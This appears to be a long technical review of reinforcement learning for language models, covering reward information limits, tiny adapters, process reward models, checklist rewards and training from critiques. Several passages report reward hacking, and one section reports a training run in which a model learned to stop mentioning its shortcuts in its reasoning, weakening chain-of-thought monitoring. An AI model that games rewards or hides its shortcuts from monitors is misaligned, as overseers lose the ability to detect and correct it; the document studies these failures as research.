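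Both claims are right, and *sft v rl* proves a version of each. A right-or-wrong verdict on each of T tokens raises the limit from 1 bit to T bits. Feedback reaches this limit when the target is a string of T random binary digits, because a policy that learns which of its guesses were right can flip the wrong ones and recover the whole string. But real feedback may be far below the limit. If a verifier judged only the final answer and copied that verdict onto every token, the T verdicts together would still carry at most 1 bit.

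Schulman also says that the limit is not fundamental and may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that learned to predict its observations, for example, could get much more information from each rollout.

In a separate exchange, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether the gradient carries far more than one bit, since it has one number for each trainable parameter. It does not carry far more than one bit from the reward function, because the reward only selects among updates that could be computed in advance. *sft v rl* compares the gradient to a long lever and the reward to a small force on it.

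Two wrong answers with the same reward still produce different gradient updates, and a single reward can change the policy's behavior on many other problems. The number of bits in the reward doesn't measure these effects, which depend on what the network has already learned.

The proof of the one-bit limit also assumes that the rollout is independent of the unknown answer. This is reasonable when a policy writes a solution unaided, but not when a coding agent runs its program during the rollout and reads the error messages, which contain information about the tests. The gradient then depends on those messages, so the one-bit limit no longer follows, although a policy gradient may use the extra information poorly.

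### Training with very few parameters

If a policy needs only a few bits to improve, a very small update should be able to store them. Morris and colleagues tested this with TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trainable parameter. It combines fixed random matrices, projected onto the main directions of the model's weights, and trains only the coefficients of the combination, which different layers can share.

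They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning at the same adapter sizes.

| Trained parameters | GRPO accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits in 16-bit precision. The GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, or 90,000 rollouts. Even if each reward supplied far less than one bit, the final adapter could store only a small part of the total.

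The 15-point gain may be inflated. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and only 91.8% after training 13 parameters, though the 88.2% figure comes from an earlier study with a different setup. Some of the 15-point gain could therefore come from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

This objection applies less to results on harder problems. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model's accuracy was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. The version of Qwen2.5 specialized in maths needed more trained parameters. Its accuracy was 37.2% before training, 43.7% with 196 parameters, 55.0% with about 100,000 and 59.5% with full fine-tuning.

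The result also depends on the starting model. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that training may mainly change a model's style, such as by making its answers longer. Their experiments cover only maths.

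GRPO trains on the model's own text, while the supervised runs used solutions that the model did not write. Supervised training may therefore have done worse because the text was unfamiliar, rather than because it contained too many bits.

A mathematical guarantee provides evidence from other subjects. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove lower limits on a trained model's accuracy on new problems from the same source as the training data. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit is the measured accuracy minus about

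√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the size of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. A small update has little room to memorize individual problems, so its measured accuracy is more likely to carry over to new ones. With 500,000 problems, keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires an update of about 14,000 bits, or under 2 kilobytes. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), an article about the same work, notes that such an update is more than 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter for their model.

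Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary rank-64 adapter and right-or-wrong rewards, plus a penalty for malformed database queries. They then distilled it into a TinyLoRA student and rounded the student's parameters to five levels. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and their guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's in all four. So the useful part of what reinforcement learning adds can be very small outside maths too.

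### Adapter size as a measure of information

Not every experiment finds that tiny adapters are enough. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than a dozen training methods on models that could already reason. On one set of maths benchmarks, the starting model averaged 40.5%. Full fine-tuning raised this to 44.9%, a rank-32 LoRA adapter to 42.5%, and VeRA, which trains far fewer parameters, to only 40.7%. They conclude that reasoning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

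However, Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher. Other results from Yin and colleagues also suggest that parameter count was not the main factor. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, scored 46.6%, beating full fine-tuning, while PiSSA, another variant at the same rank, collapsed to 0.2%.

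*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that LoRA's performance under GRPO was stable across low ranks and collapsed abruptly at high ones, the opposite of what a capacity shortage would cause. An adapter's size determines how much it can store, but its structure also affects whether training succeeds.

The number of bits an update needs also depends on the model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed supervised adapters until they kept only 90% of their gain. The same datasets required substantially different numbers of bits on different base models, and which of two datasets needed more bits could change with the model. If this also holds for reinforcement learning, 13 parameters may be enough for one model because it already has almost all the knowledge the task requires.

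### Would more bits help?

A small final update shows that an improvement takes few bits to store, but finding it can take far more work. The code of the ten-dial combination lock has only 30 bits, yet learning which dial is the first wrong one after each attempt cuts the search from about a billion attempts to about 80. The learner ends up with the same 30 bits either way, so the size of the code doesn't measure how much the better feedback helps.

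Zhu, Alur and Kang compared the two more directly by training some TinyLoRA adapters on rewards and others by distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on every token. With the same adapter size and number of steps, distillation reached 10% higher training rewards on maths. Without distillation, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. The denser feedback therefore helped the student use more of the adapter's capacity.

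*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise used only 100 problems to distill a model trained by reinforcement learning into a rank-32 adapter. The adapter matched the teacher's accuracy on two maths benchmarks for all four pairs of models. But in both studies, reinforcement learning had already produced the teacher. The comparisons leave out that earlier training, and they combine a denser signal with a teacher that has information the student lacks.

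In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis varied both the density of the signal and the size of the adapter. He or she trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with an outcome reward, step scores, or feedback on each token from a larger Qwen model. The 54 runs covered five adapter ranks and full fine-tuning. The base model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

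| Signal | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Step scores, at their peak | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's feedback on each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

With each of the three signals, a rank-1 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning, so denser feedback did not require a larger adapter. The outcome reward, the sparsest signal, also gave the best results. Its runs had only 400 groups of four rollouts, so by the log₂(M + 1) limit their rewards carried fewer than 1,000 bits. That was enough for a gain of more than 17 points, but the model could already solve over half of a similar set of problems when given four attempts.

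The runs were too short to show whether an adapter would eventually reach its capacity, and each test used only 100 problems, so a single run had a standard error of about 5 points. The three signals also favored different outputs. The outcome reward favored right answers, the teacher's feedback favored text to which the teacher assigned high probability, and the step scores favored plausible steps even if the solution never reached an answer. Under the step scores, the policy learned to write more and more steps, and its accuracy fell to about zero.

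To isolate the effect of more information, an experiment would have to keep the goal and the source of the feedback the same. For example, one verifier could write a critique of each failed rollout. One group of policies could then train on the full critiques, while another trained on the same critiques without the location and kind of error.

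## Do scores for each reasoning step recover what one final score loses?

Scoring every step gives more detail than an outcome reward. In the ten-step example, accurate step labels show where the first error is, but not what kind of error it is or how to correct it. In practice the labels are often wrong, and a policy can learn to write steps that score well without reasoning better.

### How a process reward model learns to score

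A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, often with an estimated probability that the step is correct. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions without changing the policy, or as rewards to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step, using GSM8K. The two produced similar rates of wrong final answers, but sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, the best system reduced the rate of reasoning errors to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

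For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps of maths solutions. They then sampled 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to select one. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems when they used a process reward model, trained on the step labels, and for 72% when they used a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use the scores to train the policy.

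*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labels with sampling. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often the completions reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

Sampling is cheaper than human labeling, but labeling one ten-step solution with eight completions per step still takes 80 partial rollouts. The labels also measure the chance of eventual success, which can differ from whether the step is sound. A model that writes 2x = 18 instead of 2x = 8 may notice the mistake later and still reach x = 4. It may also fail after a sound step because it cannot solve a later part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that the expense of reliable labels has confined process reward models to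 narrow domains, and that errors in automatic labels mislead training.

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing DeepSeek-R1 and decided against them. It reported that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to determine whether an intermediate step is right. It also reported that scoring steps with a learned model leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the model to counter this takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions.

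Process reward models still had low accuracy in 2025. ProcessBench tests them on maths solutions in which people have marked the errors. Its score combines a model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. *RL Tango* (2025) lists average scores of 26.6 to 42.1 out of 100 for five open process reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most such models also stay fixed while the policy changes, so they have to score kinds of text they weren't trained on. Some newer methods therefore train the verifier alongside the policy, and many of the verifiers now write out their judgements before giving a number.

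### How TANGO turns written judgements into numbers

*RL Tango* trains such a verifier without step labels. The verifier is a language model that reads a solution, comments on each step and marks it correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict agrees with the automatic check of the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nothing checks the step judgements, but rewarding the verdicts is meant to improve them too, because a verifier that reasons carefully about each step should reach better verdicts.

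TANGO first trains the verifier alone for 40 updates, then updates the policy three times for each verifier update. Most of the policy's early solutions are wrong, so the verifier could earn a high reward by rejecting everything, and it did so in early tests. TANGO prevents this by giving more weight to judgements of whichever kind of solution, right or wrong, is rarer.

Only the marks reach the policy. In a solution with K steps, each step marked correct earns 1/K and each step marked incorrect earns −1/K. TANGO subtracts the mean of all the step rewards in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The step advantage of a token is the sum of these normalized rewards for its own step and every later step in the rollout. TANGO then mixes this with the usual outcome advantage. For token t of rollout i,

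A(i, t) = (1 − α) × A_outcome(i) + α × A_step(i, t)

In the GRPO version, α starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001.

The eight attempts at 2x + 5 = 13 show the effect. Suppose the verifier marks only "2x = 18" and the jump straight to "x = 3" as incorrect. The attempts that jump to "x = 3" have two steps, including the copied equation, and the others have three.

| Step | Mark | Step advantage | Mixed advantage at α = 0.1 |
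|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 4", after correct working | Correct | +0.40 | +0.94 |
| "2x = 18" | Incorrect | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| "x = 9", after "2x = 18" | Correct | +0.40 | −0.86 |
| "x = 3", without working | Incorrect | −2.36 | −1.14 |

The correct division of 18 by 2 now has a positive step advantage. But the outcome term dominates, so the policy still receives almost the same penalty for the division as for the sign error. In longer solutions the step term can be larger, because it adds up over all the later steps.

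The leap gets a larger penalty than the sign error only because its attempt has fewer steps. The verifier may have explained the two errors quite differently, but the update does not use the explanations. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that TANGO brings back the bottleneck that written feedback was meant to remove.

Unlike outcome rewards, step scores can still train the policy when every attempt fails. If all eight attempts made the sign error, every outcome advantage would be zero, but "2x = 18" would have a step advantage of about −0.71, so the policy would become less likely to write it. Zhang and colleagues state that scalar methods give exactly zero advantage on problems the policy always fails, which is true of outcome rewards but not of step scores. However, the score would not give the policy the correct step, 2x = 8.

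### TANGO's results

The experiments started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at maths, as the verifier. The table compares GRPO with and without TANGO by the percentage of problems the policy solved on the first attempt after 200 policy updates.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with TANGO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
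| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Average of the five maths tests | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| Average of four tests outside maths | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The score on AIME 2025 doubled because TANGO solved six of the 30 problems instead of three, which is weak evidence on its own. The average gain is more convincing, because TANGO also gained more than 9 points when combined with each of two other reinforcement learning algorithms. After longer training, TANGO averaged 49.5% on the maths tests, compared with 44.8% for PRIME, an earlier method that also trains a process reward model alongside the policy using only final answers.

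TANGO matched GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 after only 60 policy updates. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the verifier and have it write a judgement of every rollout, so TANGO reduces computation by less than it reduces updates.

The gains depend on a good verifier, and inaccurate step scores can be worse than none. In a simpler experiment, models with 1.5 billion parameters had to join the last letters of each word in a list. When the verifier stayed fixed, its inaccurate step scores kept the policy from improving for about 20 updates. The policy recovered as α decayed, but it still finished below ordinary GRPO, which uses no step scores.

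After training alongside the policy in the main experiment, TANGO's verifier averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best of the five open process reward models, which still scored higher on the two easier parts of the test. So TANGO improved the policy even though its verifier still made many mistakes about individual steps. The small value of α probably helped by limiting the harm from those mistakes.

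### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A verifier that learns only from its final verdicts can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. With two options, even a random guess is right half the time.

In one test, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for such comparisons. These numbers may be somewhat too high, because the test compared each critique with one written by a person, and a valid critique could fail if it raised a different point.

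The problem was much rarer in ordinary maths solutions, where a model is unlikely to guess the answer. But TANGO's verifier is again choosing between two options when it gives a verdict on a maths solution, so it could also learn to give right verdicts with poor step judgements. On the letter-joining task, where the correct judgement of every step is known, its step judgements improved along with its verdicts. This is encouraging, but the task is far simpler than competition mathematics.

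Wang and colleagues used human critiques to improve the reward. Another language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the model's critique, and measures how well they agree. If l is the correct choice and l̂ the model's choice, the reward is

R = −1 if the format is invalid

R = 0 if l̂ ≠ l

R = 1 + λ × R_process if l̂ = l

Here R_process is 1 if the agreement is above one half and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1. For both models tested, training with this reward gave better results than training on the choice alone.

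The human critique adds at most one extra bit to each reward, but it makes the reward more accurate. On 49 hand-labeled examples, GPT-5 mini judged whether a critique was sound with 49% accuracy directly, and with 86% accuracy when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. Written feedback can therefore improve training even if the model being trained never reads it. Human critiques are expensive to collect, but Wang and colleagues reduced the cost by training another model to predict the reward where no human critique was available.

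### Checklist rewards

Many tasks have no sequence of steps to score and no single right answer. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, replace the steps with a checklist. A language model turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no requirements, and a verifier checks each one separately. With K requirements, the reward is

R = (number of requirements satisfied) / K

Suppose a response must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and have exactly three bullet points. A response that meets only two of these requirements earns 2/3, while a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0. Two imperfect responses can then get different rewards, which makes zero-advantage groups less common.

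But the checklist's answers contain more information than the reward. Three requirements can produce eight patterns of success and failure, while the reward has only four possible values. A response that leaves out Paris gets the same 2/3 as one that uses the forbidden word, even though the verifier's answers for the two responses differ.

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before training. Checklist rewards raised this to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Exact rule-based checks, which would be unavailable for most real tasks, gave 88.9%.

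To see how much the checklist itself contributed, Dash and colleagues also had each verifier give one verdict on the whole response.

| Verifier | Checklist | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.0 | 85.6 |

The checklist helped only with the weaker verifier, which fits the paper's theoretical explanation that averaging several judgements reduces noise. A single yes-or-no judgement has a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K independent judgements has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six requirements. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

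Averaging also gives a response that meets five of six requirements most of the reward for a complete success. A poor checklist makes this problem worse. In shorter runs with the 20-billion-parameter verifier, the score was 75.1% when the untrained policy wrote the checklists, 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, and 85.9% when the checklists contained the prompts' true requirements.

A policy that judges its own responses can raise its reward more easily by judging leniently than by improving the responses. When Dash and colleagues used the policy as its own verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. They attribute the fall to the verifier approving almost everything. Adding training on correctly labeled judgements and a penalty for approving parts of failed responses raised the score to 77.0% after 100 updates, which was still well below the results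 with a separate verifier.

### Redistributing credit within a rollout

Adding a step score to the reward changes what the policy is trained to maximize. An alternative is to keep the outcome reward unchanged and use feedback to decide which steps get the most credit for it.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that have to ask questions before answering. In one of the tasks, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses among possible answers to a medical question. It has to ask useful questions and use the replies. If it ignores the replies, useful questions do not improve its results and earn no credit. If it asks poor questions, it has little chance to learn to use replies. Zou and colleagues call this trap *information self-locking*.

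To test how much the agent depended on the patient's replies, the researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown". Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the agent's score by 10.8 points, from 41.3 to 30.5. After training on outcome rewards, it lowered the score by 5.5 points, from 61.0 to 55.5. Training had therefore made the agent more accurate but less reliant on the replies.

Their method, AREW, uses simple signals about each turn, called directional critiques. When the agent asks which medicines a patient takes, the question gets a positive critique if the agent learns that the patient takes isoniazid, and a negative one if the patient cannot answer. AREW then shifts advantage within the rollout from turns with negative critiques to turns with positive ones. Across nine tasks, it improved final performance by up to 60 points, and it still helped when the critiques were noisy.

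Sixty points is the largest gain, not the average. These critiques are much simpler than written ones, since each gives only a direction. They work because the environment makes it easy to tell whether a question produced new information. It is much harder to tell whether a line of a proof brought the solution closer. The critiques also change the update even though the outcome reward stays the same, so consistently biased critiques could train bad habits.

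### What happens when reasoning becomes a target

A policy can raise its step scores without improving its answers, as Gernitis's policy did by adding more and more steps. TANGO guards against this by dividing each reward by the number of steps and by reducing α as training goes on. Wang and colleagues chose an agreement measure that penalizes irrelevant points, because rewarding a critique only for the share of human points it covered tended to cause reward hacking.

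Another problem arises when a policy can change what it writes without changing what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analyzing a small existing run that was not part of any production model. It measured signs of reward hacking, or shortcuts, and how often the model mentioned them.

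Google measured open discussion of shortcuts by the frequency of hacking-related terms, which fell by 61% during training. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. So the model's reasoning looked much better even though its behavior had become worse.

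Google also examined a comparable run without the pressure on the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure caused the fall in the other run. The evidence comes from only two runs, but the mechanism is plausible. Pressure against visible hacking can train a model to stop taking shortcuts, but it can also train the model to stop writing about them, which may be easier to learn.

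The loss matters because written reasoning helps people detect cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. This advantage shrinks if the model's shortcuts no longer appear in its reasoning.

The same risk applies to any feedback that changes the probability of particular reasoning steps. A scorer that checks arithmetic is not meant to penalize honesty, but it may penalize a false start that the policy later corrects, and the policy could then learn to leave false starts out of its written reasoning. Written feedback does not remove the risk. Training on the critique "you planned to hard-code the expected output" could make the policy less likely to hard-code the output, or only less likely to write down its plan to do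 so.

Rewarding only the final result puts less direct pressure on the policy to make its reasoning look good to the verifier. In STRIDE, by Zhang and colleagues, the policy reads a critique before trying again, and the reward depends on whether the new answer is right. A misleading critique may waste an attempt, but the policy earns no reward for making its reasoning look better.

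## How can a model learn from a critique it will not have at test time?

A policy that is given a critique before trying again can improve its second answer without improving its first. Users of a finished model usually want a good first answer, which the model has to produce before anyone has critiqued it.

Song and colleagues measured this gap by using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations in which it attempted a problem, received a critique, and tried again. On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying, the trained model solved 35.2% on its first attempt and 63.6% by its second. Ordinary GRPO, with one attempt and no critique, reached 37.3%. On a path-finding task, the two-attempt model solved 38.4% on its first attempt and 83.6% by its second, and ordinary GRPO reached 38.5%.

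Let x₀ be the original problem, y₀ the first attempt and c₀ the critique. The policy writes its second attempt, y₁, from a prompt x₁ that contains all three. Two-attempt training rewards success on either attempt, so the policy can raise its reward just by getting better at following critiques. That improves π(y₁ | x₁), but only π(y | x₀) matters after training, when there is no critique.

### Imitating revised answers

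One solution is to have the model revise its answer using the critique, then train it to produce the revision from the problem alone. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators wrote a comment on the most important flaw in each of 5,000 model-written summaries. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that best followed the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision after seeing only the post.

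Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that the revisions were better training data. Adding a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries raised the win rate to 50.8%.

Most of the improvement came from having the model try again, with or without a comment. Judges preferred its revised summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time when it revised without a comment and 63.9% of the time when it had one. But comments did make the model more likely to fix the flaw that the annotator had named, which it did in 49.6% of cases with the comment and 30.8% without it.

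The method also needs a model that can follow a critique. When asked to remove particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version only 8.2%. Much smaller models can now revise their own answers, which makes it practical to repeat the process throughout reinforcement learning.

### Self Distillation

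Song and colleagues propose two methods for doing this. The first, *Self Distillation*, also trains the policy to produce its second attempt from the original problem, but it weights each attempt by an advantage. The added update is

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

The policy wrote y₁ after reading the critique, but the update changes the probability of writing y₁ without the critique. The prompt for the second attempt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution that does not mention the critique or the earlier attempt. Otherwise, the policy might learn to mention a critique even when it has not received one.

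The choice of baseline matters because the usual one, the average reward of the second attempts in the group, would make the policy learn less often from better critiques. When the critiques are good, nearly all the second attempts succeed, and many groups become zero-advantage groups. With eight attempts per group, this happens to about 43% of groups when the success rate after the critique is 90%, and to 92% when it is 99%.

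Self Distillation therefore subtracts the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight second attempts are right. Averaging the second attempts would give a baseline of 1, so every advantage would be 0. Averaging the first attempts gives a baseline of 0.25, so every second attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely. As the policy's first attempts improve, the baseline rises and the updates shrink, reaching zero only when the policy does as well without the critique as with it.

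Another option would be to subtract each first attempt's own reward from the reward of the attempt that followed. Song and colleagues point out that this is usually noisier and gives no credit to a good second solution if the first was also right.

A further complication is that the second attempts come from the wrong distribution. A policy gradient for π(y | x₀) assumes that the policy sampled its text from x₀, but it sampled y₁ from x₁. The standard correction multiplies each update by an *importance weight*:

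π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁)

This makes the gradient correct on average. However, an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. On AIME 2024 problems, Song and colleagues found that the log-probability of each token differed by 0.13 on average, a factor of about 1.14. Over a whole answer, the average difference was 142, a factor of about 10⁶². With weights that vary this much, a few answers would dominate the update.

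Training remained unstable even when Song and colleagues limited the weights to a narrow range, so they dropped the weights. Their proof that the first-attempt baseline leaves the gradient unbiased assumes the weights, so it does not cover the final method. That method is better understood as a form of imitation that favors successful revisions, discourages failed ones and fades as the policy improves. It performed better than training only on the correct revisions.

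Like any outcome reward, this one does not measure the quality of the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the policy gets a five-person puzzle wrong, and the critic points out that its answer assumed what it was trying to prove. In the second attempt, the policy goes through the statements again, proposes a truth table, and then states the right answer without deriving it. Self Distillation would reinforce this text as much as it would a valid proof.

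*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a related approach for models that imitate people. It trains the policy on revised answers so that the policy no longer needs the feedback, and it uses GRPO to improve the revisions.

### Feedback Modeling

The second method of Song and colleagues, *Feedback Modeling*, trains the policy to write the critique. After each attempt, a separate prompt shows the policy the problem and its own answer and asks for a critique. Training then raises the probability of the critique that the real critic wrote. The full objective is to maximize

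J − λ · E[ Σₕ −log π(cₕ | xₕ, yₕ) ]

where J is the expected total reward over the attempts, h counts the attempts, and λ, set to 0.2, determines how much the critiques count. Nothing in the second term asks for a better answer. The policy could in principle become an excellent critic and remain a poor solver, although both tasks use the same network.

Song and colleagues offer two propositions to explain why it might help. Proposition 4.1 describes the weakness of learning from rewards alone. Let ε be the pass rate, and consider what each rollout contributes to the gradient in any one direction. A failed rollout has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing, so the mean contribution is ε times the mean among successes, while the root mean square is √ε times that among successes. The signal-to-noise ratio, the first divided by the second, is therefore at most √ε. At a pass rate of 1%, the ratio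 is at most 0.1, and it takes on the order of 100 rollouts just to learn which way to move the parameters along that direction. The proof uses raw rewards, but subtracting the pass rate as a baseline would barely change the limit when successes are rare.

According to the same proposition, successes may provide little information about some directions even with unlimited data. If the successful rollouts are all alike in some respect, rewarding them gives the policy almost no information about what would happen if it changed in that respect.

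According to Proposition 4.2, predicting critiques does move the network's internal representation in these neglected directions. The proposition assumes that the rollouts keep coming from the original policy and that the policy's scores are a linear function of the representation. It also assumes that the policy's predicted critiques differ systematically from the real ones in the neglected directions, and that the real critiques vary in all of them.

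The result depends mostly on these assumptions. Song and colleagues prove that the representation moves, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the policy earns more reward. Part of the predicted movement comes only from variation in the critiques, so random comments would produce that part too. The propositions make it plausible that critiques could fill a gap, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

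Training on critiques alone can make a model much worse. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict short, general critiques, and its average accuracy on five maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the method can work with detailed critiques, and in *Critique-GRPO*, fine-tuning on step-by-step critiques raised a similar model's average from 32.0% to 34.8%. Feedback Modeling avoids some of this risk because it also trains the model on its answers with reinforcement learning. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) tests the effect in isolation by training agents only to explain their own experience, then removing the explanations before they act again.

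### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Song and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the critic. They gave the critic the problem and the attempt, but no reference solution, and asked it for concrete hints in under 200 words. The table shows percentage accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
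|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

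The gains on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path are far too large to be noise, even with only 200 test puzzles per task. On Shortest Path, ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid. A critic can break this pattern by identifying a legal move the policy missed.

On MATH-500, the gains over one-attempt GRPO are between 2 and 8 points. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems resemble the training problems, as they do for the puzzles, where the same program generated both. In mathematics, the choice of training problems mattered about as much as the critiques. Switching from DAPO to DeepMath problems raised ordinary GRPO's score by 3.2 points. On DAPO problems, Self Distillation raised the score by 2.2 points and Feedback Modeling raised it by 4.1.

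Two-attempt training usually leaves the first attempt unchanged, but Binary Matrix is an exception. The task is to find each cell's distance to the nearest 0 in a grid of 0s and 1s. One-attempt GRPO reached 12.5%, while two-attempt GRPO reached 95.0% on the first attempt. This is close to the results of both new methods, so they add little to ordinary training with critiques on this task. Song and colleagues do not explain this improvement. Perhaps a critique lets the policy find a general procedure, which it can then use without the critique because the same network writes both attempts.

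To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. The policy still made a second attempt, and Self Distillation still trained on that attempt. Accuracy on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500 was clearly lower than with full critiques. Under two-attempt GRPO, by contrast, full critiques made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, because that method could not reliably transfer what the policy gained from them.

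The control shows that a second attempt alone does not explain the gains. But the control removes both the extra detail of a full critique and the stronger model's judgement, so it cannot separate their effects.

Feedback Modeling is also useful at test time, because the trained policy can critique itself. Song and colleagues let the policy write and follow its own critiques for up to five rounds. Its accuracy improved more than that of a policy trained only with rewards, but most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

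### Adding revised answers to a GRPO group

*Critique-GRPO* uses critiques only on problems where every first attempt fails. The policy revises each failed attempt using a critique of it, and the verifier scores the revisions. The method then adds a few revisions, preferably correct ones, to the group of original attempts, which would give no update on their own because their rewards are all equal. For example, if one correct revision joins eight failed attempts, the average reward is 1/9. The revision has an advantage of +8/9 and each failed attempt has −1/9, since this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

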